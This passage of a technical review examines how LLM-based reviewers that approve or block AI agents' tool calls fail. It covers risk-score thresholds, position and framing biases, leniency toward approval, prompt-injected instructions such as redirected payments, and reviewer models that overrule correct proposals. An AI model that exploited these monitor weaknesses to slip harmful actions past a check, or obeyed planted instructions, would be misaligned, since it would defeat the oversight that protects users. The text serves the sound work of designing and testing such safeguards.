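*Video-SafetyBench* (2025) applied the same idea to a scale from 1 to 5, using the average of the five numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each, as the score. A threshold of 2.85 agreed best with human labels, matching them 91% of the time. The model was judging harmful text about videos, so neither figure applies directly to tool calls.

#### An average of several ratings

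Averaging repeated ratings removes random variation but not a consistent mistake. If the errors in any two ratings have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average of *n* ratings, compared with a single rating, is

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

When ratings have a correlation of 0.95, averaging five of them reduces the error variance by only 4%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found similar correlations for Qwen3 models, though for votes between two answers. Five votes raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

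Changing the prompt between ratings works better than repeating it. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score each text ten times on a five-point scale. Ten ratings agreed detectably better with human scores when the printed order of the scores varied than when it stayed the same, in eight of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Random orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones. Where varying the order helped, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain and five gave about 85%.

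#### Separate ratings

A single rating combines how likely an action is to be harmful with how bad the harm would be. An action with a 30% chance of causing a loss of 2 might get the same score as one with a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of 500. When *c* is 1, the rule allows the first action and blocks the second.

A developer can instead ask for separate ratings of authorisation, reversibility and scope. The authorisation rating helps to estimate *p*, the chance that the user did not want the action, while the other two help to set *L*. Separate ratings would also make some mistakes easier to find. The Claude Code classifier that Ji and colleagues tested seemed to respond to how dangerous an action looked, not to whether the user had permitted it. A low authorisation rating on an approved action would reveal that mistake.

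The ratings still need a rule for combining them. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the Codex reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one if the user has authorised it sufficiently. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) also has the judge assess authorisation and intrinsic safety independently, but doesn't let a user's consent excuse an unsafe action. If a user explicitly asks an agent to delete a table that other people depend on, the Codex reviewer could approve the deletion while the JEV judge could count it as unsafe.

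Having the software combine the ratings is safer than asking the model for an overall score. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) found that models' ratings of individual criteria did not fully account for their overall scores. Asking for all the ratings in one prompt can also distort them. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the criteria changed the scores.

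### Favourite numbers and the length of the scale

Models asked for a number from 0 to 100 use very few of them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models factual and mathematical questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers but was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did.

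If risk ratings bunch in the same way, most changes to a threshold will affect no decisions, but a few will affect many. Suppose a reviewer gives 30% of actions a score of exactly 80. Moving the threshold from 76 to 79 might change no decisions, but a rule that approves scores "below 80" and one that approves "80 or below" would differ on that 30%. A developer should look at the distribution of scores before choosing a threshold.

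Dai and Wang also compared confidence scales of different lengths. They measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its accuracy. A score of 1 means that the confidence ratings lost no information. All seven models did better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100, though the gains were small. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89.

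Unusual ranges made the ratings worse. On a scale of 60 to 100, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.69, because models kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading their answers over the range. On a scale of 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's answers were clearly outside the range.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the closest agreement between models and people on a scale of 0 to 5, which Dai and Wang had found to be the worst scale. Six models and 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the models' average and the students' average, where 1 means identical scores, was 0.853 on the scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. However, Li and colleagues allowed fractions, so their short scale was not coarse, and they measured agreement with people instead of how well models detect their own errors. Neither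 study shows which scale is best for scoring risk.

A threshold also can't be converted from one scale to another by multiplication alone. When Li and colleagues had the same model score the same items on all three scales, its rescaled scores agreed closely on toxic language (0.949 on average) but less well on open-ended answers (0.740). For Mistral 7B, agreement on open-ended answers was only 0.479. A threshold of 80 out of 100 may therefore block different actions than a threshold of 4 out of 5.

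### The order and format of the prompt

A rating scale with a description for each score is a multiple-choice question, so a model's preference for one position can affect the score. Xu and colleagues varied the order of the five scores so that each appeared equally often in each position. A model without a position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions at close to equal rates.

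Gemma's preference would raise scores on a risk scale printed from lowest to highest, making the check stricter, while GPT-OSS-20B's would lower them, making the check more lenient. Printing the scale from highest to lowest would reverse both effects.

Adding options did not steadily reduce the bias. For five of the six models, it was weakest on scales of three or five options and strongest on scales of two or nine. This modestly favors a short scale over either a two-way verdict or a long list of described scores.

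*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adds two variations a developer could test: changing the score labels and the score attached to an example answer. If an approval prompt shows a sample command with a risk score of 2, the model might rate other commands closer to 2.

Feuer and colleagues found that reformatting an answer changed judges' scores, though its meaning stayed nearly the same. Their remedy shrinks the scores toward a central value and adds random noise, which keeps any remaining effect of the format within a chosen limit with high probability. That may suit a ranking of chatbots, but in an approval check the noise could determine whether the software deletes a table.

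### Describing the same risk as a gain or a loss

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a score avoids the biases of a verdict, because each answer in the study included both. Its 240 scenarios cover health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their savings in a friend's startup. One version gave a 60% chance of a positive outcome, and another gave the equivalent 40% chance that the investment would not lead to one.

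Seven models gave a recommendation of "yes", "no" or "uncertain", along with a risk level from 1 to 5. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Only 0.63% were direct reversals between "yes" and "no". When the wording switched from gain to loss, the most common changes were from "uncertain" to "no" (1,301 cases) and from "yes" to "uncertain" (681 cases), and the average risk level rose by 0.285 points.

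On average, the loss wording made both the recommendations and the risk levels more cautious. The risk level rose in all seven models, but not always in proportion to the changes in recommendation.

| Model | Recommendations that changed | Average rise in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% | 0.45 |
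| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.12 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.88, but it falls to 0.47 without GPT-4o mini. The study does not report whether the individual answers with a changed recommendation were also the ones with a higher risk level. The answer format also put the recommendation before the risk level, so the first may have influenced the second. A developer who wants a risk score that depends less on the recommendation should ask for the score first or in a separate call.

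Another test suggests that the two shifts had a common cause. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the scenarios for three of the models so that each stated both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. The share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same rate at which a model's answers differed when it received the same prompt again. The average rise in risk level disappeared. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves helped less: 22.8% of recommendations still changed, and the risk level still rose by 0.15.

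These were requests for advice, not tool calls, but a reviewer could see similar wording in an agent's remarks. An agent might report that a backup covers 95% of the records or that it lacks 5% of them. The software can show both figures when they are available, which would be an easy precaution for yes-or-no and scored checks.

### Comparing verdicts and scores on the same actions

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare yes-or-no verdicts with risk scores on the same agent actions, using the same model and otherwise identical instructions. Lu, Zhang and Wang compared two-option answers with a continuous scale, but not on agent actions.

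Trębacz and colleagues report the share of dangerous actions that the Codex reviewer denied, but not how that share would change with a different threshold. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of those with planted instructions to run remote code, reveal secrets or upload data. When the planted-instruction cases also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. The reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and the researchers often agreed. At least some of the misses therefore resulted from the reviewer's threshold rather than a failure to detect the danger.

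A score can be used with many thresholds, while a verdict has one fixed setting, so a fair comparison depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose a yes-or-no check blocks 4% of harmless actions and misses 20% of harmful ones. The developer should choose the score threshold that also blocks 4% of harmless actions, then test it on new cases. If the scored check still misses 20% of harmful actions, the score has made the check adjustable but no better at recognising harm. If it misses 12%, the score has also improved the reviewer's judgment. Comparing the verdict with an arbitrary threshold, such as 5 out of 10, would not distinguish between these outcomes.

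### When a score helps

A risk score helps most when the reviewer ranks actions well but approves too readily. Suppose the reviewer rates most harmless commands 1 out of 10 and most harmful ones 4. It might approve both kinds if asked for a yes-or-no verdict, and a guessed threshold of 5 would also let nearly all of them through. A developer with labelled cases would see the gap and set the threshold at 3, which would block most of the harmful commands even though the reviewer still scores them too low.

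A threshold set on labelled cases works only if the reviewer's lean is the same in use. If the reviewer rates harmful commands 2 when they appear as its own earlier message, the threshold of 3 misses them. Like corrections to answer probabilities, the threshold needs recalibrating whenever the prompt or reviewer model changes.

Without labelled cases, using a risk score mostly moves the bias toward approval into the score, where it is harder to notice because a rating of 2 out of 10 looks like a measurement. The score can still be useful for ranking actions, for example when a person has time to inspect only the 20 riskiest each day. Ranking needs no threshold, and a bias that lowers every rating equally doesn't change the order.

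## Requiring the reviewer to weigh an alternative

Verdicts, critiques and risk scores concern one action at a time. A developer can instead show the reviewer a second course of action and ask which is better. For the request to "clean up old branches", the reviewer might compare deleting the branches on the server with listing them and asking the user which to delete.

A comparison can cancel some kinds of leniency. Suppose a reviewer rates actions out of ten, approves anything above 5, and rates every action two points too high. The deletion deserves a 4, and asking the user deserves a 7. Judged alone, the deletion gets a 6 and passes. Side by side, the two options get 6 and 9, so the reviewer chooses to ask. If *P* is the merit of the proposed action, *A* the merit of the alternative and *m* the error, the reviewer picks the proposal when

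*P* + *m* > *A* + *m*

and *m* drops out.

Acquiescence bias cancels out in a comparison only if it affects both options equally. A reviewer who favors the agent's proposal because it is the default will overrate only the proposal. General leniency toward actions has the same effect when the alternative is a refusal. A comparison also doesn't show whether the better option is good enough. If both options are harmful, the reviewer can correctly prefer the better one and still let a harmful action run.

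### Considering the opposite

The idea of requiring a judge to consider an alternative comes from research on people. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Their two experiments examined how people take in new evidence on social issues and how they test impressions of someone's personality. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the idea to anchoring, in which a value people have just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. Experts who listed arguments against the value were less influenced by it.

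Telling a language model to resist an anchor seems to do little. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o by showing them an "expert" opinion before they answered. Prompts to ignore the opinion or reflect on the answer did not effectively reduce its influence. The paper suggests supplying information from several angles instead, which is closer to considering the opposite.

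The most direct test on language models is a guessing game in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026). The model started with three numbers that fit a hidden rule. On each of up to 45 turns, it guessed the rule, proposed three new numbers and learned whether they fit. Models often proposed only numbers that fit their current guess, so they were slow to discover that it was wrong.

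The researchers tried two remedies designed for people. In one prompt, they told the model to choose numbers that were opposite to the previous ones in some respect. In the other, they told it to track both the hidden rule and its complement. Together, the prompts raised the average rate of discovery from 42% to 56%. Those averages match the published results only for the six configurations in which models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the average was 19% with the plain prompt, 25% with the opposites prompt and 13% with the two-rule prompt.

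The game gives the model feedback after every test, but a reviewer gets none before it decides. A developer could still adapt the method by asking the reviewer what would have to be true for a command to be wrong, then having the software check it. For the branch deletion, the reviewer might ask whether any branch contains unmerged work. Nobody seems to have tested this on approvals, and a reviewer required to look for objections may invent them.

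### Comparing two items or judging one

A judge can often distinguish two items by comparing them even when it would give them the same score. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), both judge models were more accurate when they compared descriptions of simulated landings than when they scored them. One judge gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half the pairs formed from its scores were ties. *R-WoM* (2025) reports that computer-use agents also performed better when a model ranked the candidate actions together than when it scored each one separately.

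This advantage may come from where a judge's scores fall on the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested methods for judging research papers and found that comparison lost its advantage when each method was recalibrated to its own base rate. Comparison had improved where the scores fell, but it hadn't ranked the papers any better. If the same is true of tool calls, a developer could get the benefit more easily by resetting the threshold of a risk score.

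Having the reviewer choose between two named actions removes the words "yes" and "no", but the options still have an order. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that asking which of two answers is better gives more dependable results than asking for a score. But the first answer had an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, and for one system it was 25 points. Showing the reviewer each pair in both orders would reveal choices that depend on position, as swapping answer letters does for verdicts.

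Comparisons are also easier to sway with irrelevant details. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested "distractor features", qualities a judge likes but that don't make an answer better. Adding them reversed about 35% of preferences between two answers but only 9% of absolute scores. An agent's assurance that a command is "standard practice" might therefore mislead a reviewer more in a comparison than in a yes-or-no check.

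Requiring a choice between two about equally good options can make it look as if the reviewer prefers one when it doesn't. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of ten. The model still picked winners when it had to choose, but its choices often changed when the researchers repeated the question. In an approval check, that instability would matter most if the reviewer missed a serious flaw in one of two similar commands.

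### When the reviewer can overrule the agent

A reviewer that can substitute another action may abandon a good one. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested this with two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each of 96 tasks offered seven policies and described the preferences of seven parties. A policy qualified only if it was within a set distance of one protected party's preferences. The best policy was the qualifying one with the smallest total distance from all seven parties' preferences.

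Each model reviewed every task three times, once with the best policy as the proposal, once with a policy that violated the protected party's limit, and once with a policy that respected the limit but was not the best. The form always asked the reviewer to recommend a policy, which could be the one proposed, and the software adopted the recommendation. Each model replaced 85 of the 96 proposals that were already the best policy with worse ones.

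That number alone doesn't show a tendency to change things, because a reviewer that picked one of the seven policies at random would replace about 82 of 96. Over all 288 reviews, each model ended up with the best policy only about 8% of the time, so neither could do the task well. When the models made their own proposals, they mostly chose policies that favoured the protected party as much as possible instead of the best permitted policy for everyone. They may have made the same mistake when reviewing.

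Ali then used 48 of the tasks to test a menu with three options: retain the proposal, replace it or escalate. Under the instructions, the reviewer could replace the proposal only if a named alternative was better, and had to escalate if it could not verify the comparison.

| Result with the menu | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals kept | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Violations replaced with a permitted policy | 27 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
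| Acceptable proposals replaced with the best policy | 0 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Acceptable proposals replaced with a violation | 0 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

Qwen no longer replaced most correct proposals, but it approved 19 of the 48 violations, and its other two replacements still broke the limit.

A lack of skill alone does not easily explain Mistral's results. The same 48 tasks appeared with each kind of proposal. When the proposal was acceptable but not the best, Mistral found the best policy in 30 tasks. When the best policy was itself the proposal, Mistral rejected it every time, even in those 30 tasks. Something about the review format apparently led it to replace whatever the agent had proposed, which is the opposite of a bias toward approval.

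Neither model ever used the "escalate" option to report that it could not verify an answer. A capable reviewer would have had no reason to, because the prompt contained all the numbers needed for the comparison. But both models made many mistakes, so a developer should not count on an "escalate" option to catch a reviewer's mistakes.

### Requiring evidence for a replacement

Ali also tested a rule that limits when a reviewer can overrule the agent. The reviewer must fill in a record showing that the proposal violates the protected party's limit and that the replacement respects it. The software checks the record against the task data and keeps the original proposal if the record is wrong or incomplete.

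The rule can't harm a correct proposal, because an accurate record can't show a violation that doesn't exist, but it also can't improve a proposal that is merely second best. To learn how much each effect matters, Ali applied both rules to the same reviewer answers. He repeated the experiment with public projects, where a choice had to stay within a budget and serve enough people from a protected group. The best choice was the one with the greatest public benefit.

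| Task | Model | Correct proposals saved, of 96 | Improvements lost, of 96 | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen | 85 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Policies | Mistral | 85 | 6 | 6.6% |
| Public projects | Qwen | 57 | 49 | 46.2% |
| Public projects | Mistral | 39 | 84 | 68.3% |

The last column gives the share of permitted proposals that must already be correct for the rule to increase the number of best choices. If the rule saves *s* correct proposals and loses *r* improvements, each out of 96, the break-even share is

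*r* / (*s* + *r*)

For Qwen on public projects, this is 49 / (57 + 49), or 46.2%. If a smaller share of the permitted proposals were correct, letting the reviewer change anything would produce more best choices.

The rule blocked only two of Qwen's successful repairs of violations on public projects and none of Mistral's. With the menu, it would have kept all 48 correct proposals that Mistral replaced and prevented Mistral's five new violations, but it would also have discarded Mistral's 30 improvements.

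The models' own proposals are a less artificial mix. Qwen proposed the best choice eight times, a violation 14 times and an acceptable but not the best choice 74 times. Unrestricted review changed two wrong choices to the best one and made seven of the eight best choices worse. With the evidence rule, review corrected one choice and made none of the best choices worse. For Mistral, unrestricted review corrected six choices and made all four of its best choices worse, while the evidence rule left the number of best choices unchanged.

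In an approval check, this rule would work well for facts that software can look up. If a user asks an agent to pay account B but the agent proposes paying account C, the reviewer can cite both account numbers, and the software can confirm that they differ. Ali recommends evidence rules for budgets, authorisation boundaries and similar limits.

The rule would work badly for the request to "clean up old branches". No record shows whether the user meant the branches on the server, so the reviewer could not produce the required evidence and the deletion would run. For irreversible actions, a developer could instead require evidence that the user authorised the action. The check would then block many harmless actions for which permission was clear to a person but hard to document.

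These results come from two small models choosing from tables of seven options. They show that two reviewers can respond very differently to the same options, but the error rates may not carry over to stronger models or to shell commands.

### PROVISO's value comparison

PROVISO, the controller Yan and colleagues built, learns from examples with known outcomes how to compare actions. It is a small neural network of 17.4 million parameters that reads text through a separate language encoder. It receives the user's request, the deployment's rules, the material the agent has read, the proposed action and an alternative, with each passage labelled by source.

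For each action, the controller estimates a value between 0 and 1, which represents the chance that the result will be both safe and useful. It departs from the proposal when

value of the alternative − value of the proposal > cut-off

In the invoice example, where a planted line has led the agent to propose paying account C instead of B, the controller might estimate a value of 0.03 for paying C and 0.90 for paying B (both values are invented). The difference, 0.87, exceeds any reasonable cut-off, so the software pays B. When two actions have similar values, a higher cut-off makes the controller more likely to keep the action the agent proposed.

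The comparison adds nothing when the alternative is a refusal. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is harmful. Running the action is right with probability 1 − *p*, and refusing is right with probability *p*, so the difference in value is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This depends only on *p*, so the check is an ordinary risk score with a threshold. In the test on tool calls, the controller blocked any call whose estimated chance of harm was 0.5% or more.

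Yan and colleagues tested PROVISO on four tasks. In three of them, the only alternative was a refusal. The table compares PROVISO with a leading competing defence on each task.

| Task | Alternative | PROVISO | Competing defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe tool calls | Refusal | Missed 1 of 340, blocked 5 of 367 safe calls | TS-Guard missed 33 and blocked 20 |
| Malicious add-on packages | Refusal | Missed 26 of 150, blocked 15 of 1,500 harmless ones | SkillGate missed 55 and blocked 19 |
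| Harmful user requests | Refusal | Risk score of 0, completed 80 of 80 harmless tasks | AGrail had a risk score of 2.65 and completed 35 |
| Planted instructions | Another course of action | Completed 2,149 of 2,516 attacked tasks, 7 attacks succeeded | SecAlign completed 2,097 and 87 attacks succeeded |

The comparison favours PROVISO because the researchers trained it separately on data from each test but ran the other defences as released. They did not test attacks designed to fool PROVISO.

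### Whether the alternative produced the gain

The large gains on tool calls, packages and harmful requests can't have come from comparing two courses of action, because the only alternative in the check was a refusal. They must have come from better training data or better use of the evidence.

The paper's ablations, which change one component and measure the effect, support this, although none of them removed the alternative. Removing the training signal that helps the controller select passages from a package lowered F1 by 16.7 points. Replacing the controller's method of reading those passages with a simpler network of the same size lowered F1 by 37.2 points. Removing the labels for each passage's source changed F1 by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. On a separate payment task, preventing the controller from returning to the evidence after its first comparison reduced successful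 payments from 88.5% to 78.5%.

The test with planted instructions comes closest. For each task, the researchers ran two complete attempts in separate copies of the environment, one by a default agent and one by an agent that removes suspicious instructions. The default agent completed 2,066 of the 2,516 attacked tasks without a successful attack, and the other agent completed 2,034. Using PROVISO to choose between the two attempts raised the total to 2,147, which is 81 tasks (3.2 percentage points) more than the default agent alone.

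In one task, a friend had overpaid for dinner and the user wanted to refund the difference. The default agent asked for today's date and stopped. The other agent ignored a planted instruction and sent the refund, and PROVISO selected that attempt. Checking only for harm would have given no reason to reject the first attempt, which was safe but didn't send the refund.

The 81 extra tasks show that it helps to have a second attempt and to choose case by case, but not that the controller needs to see both attempts together. A simpler check could judge only the default attempt and switch to the other whenever it rejected the default. Yan and colleagues did not test that version, so the value of the comparison itself is still unknown.

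### Where the alternative comes from

#### Refusal as the only alternative

If the only alternative to approval is refusal, the reviewer has no more work than in an ordinary check, but some tasks are left unfinished. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a set of learned guardrails for a coding agent. Human reviewers found 129 runs in which the guardrails prevented an abnormal action. In 29 of these, the agent also failed to complete some harmless work. The total rises to 55 when runs with no safety gain are included.

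A check can recover some of this work by giving the agent a reason and letting it try again, as *OSGuard* (2026) does. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that control robots, warns that replanning takes time and can still produce an unsafe plan. The reviewer still judges each new proposal alone, so any general leniency affects every attempt.

#### An alternative from the reviewer

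A reviewer can propose a replacement in the same reply as its verdict, so this design needs only one model call. But nothing then checks the replacement. With Ali's menu, Mistral replaced three correct proposals and five acceptable ones with policies that violated the limit. The reviewer might also favour its own suggestion, since models often judge an action more leniently when they have just written it.

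A safer version would send the replacement to the agent as advice, then run a new review of the agent's next proposal. This adds at least two model calls, but a mistaken suggestion can't run without a check.

#### Several actions from the agent

Agents often have a better option than the one they prefer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, examined points where an agent could have used different tools. At 49% of these points, the tool the agent ranked higher had led to success less often than an alternative in the same situation. Correcting the mistake later was difficult, and 76% of failed runs could not be recovered even after the researchers undid the last four steps.

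Having the agent write several actions helps only if the reviewer can tell which is better. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) had a nine-billion-parameter model write eight candidate commands at each step of a terminal task. The model completed 50.0% of tasks without any selection and 68.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol chose among the candidates. The table shows the results when the small model chose among its own candidates.

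| Method of choosing | Review calls per step | Review tokens per run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight in one list | 1 | 600 | 51.0% |
| A score for each | 8 | 7,000 | Slightly over 51% |
| Every pair | 28 | 125,700 | 54.8% |

Comparing pairs worked best but needed about 200 times as many tokens as the single list. A stronger reviewer using the single list did much better than a weak reviewer comparing pairs. Having the small model name the better command without explaining why reduced the total cost by 21% and increased the number of tasks completed, but doing this worsened results for models both smaller and larger than that one.

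Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, found similar gains with larger agents. Choosing from eight candidates raised the share of tasks completed from 47.5% to 55.2% for Qwen3.6-35B and from 73.3% to 76.7% for K2-Horizon-375B. The agents needed about half as many steps, but each run used 5.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 2.0% to 4.4% for Qwen and from 0% to 1.5% for K2-Horizon.

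These experiments measured progress on a task, which can conflict with safety. Bhandari and colleagues told the selecting model to choose the action most likely to make real progress. It tended to choose edits and tests over commands that only read files, and longer commands that chained several steps over shorter ones. A reviewer with the same instructions might choose deleting the branches over listing them first. An approval check should instead tell the reviewer to choose the action that best serves the user within what the user has authorised.

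The candidates may also share a flaw. If the planted line in the invoice has misled the agent, all eight proposed payments may go to account C, and a reviewer that must pick one will send the money there. The reviewer therefore needs an option to run none of them. To use that option well, it has to judge whether even the best candidate is acceptable, and that judgment can still be biased toward approval.
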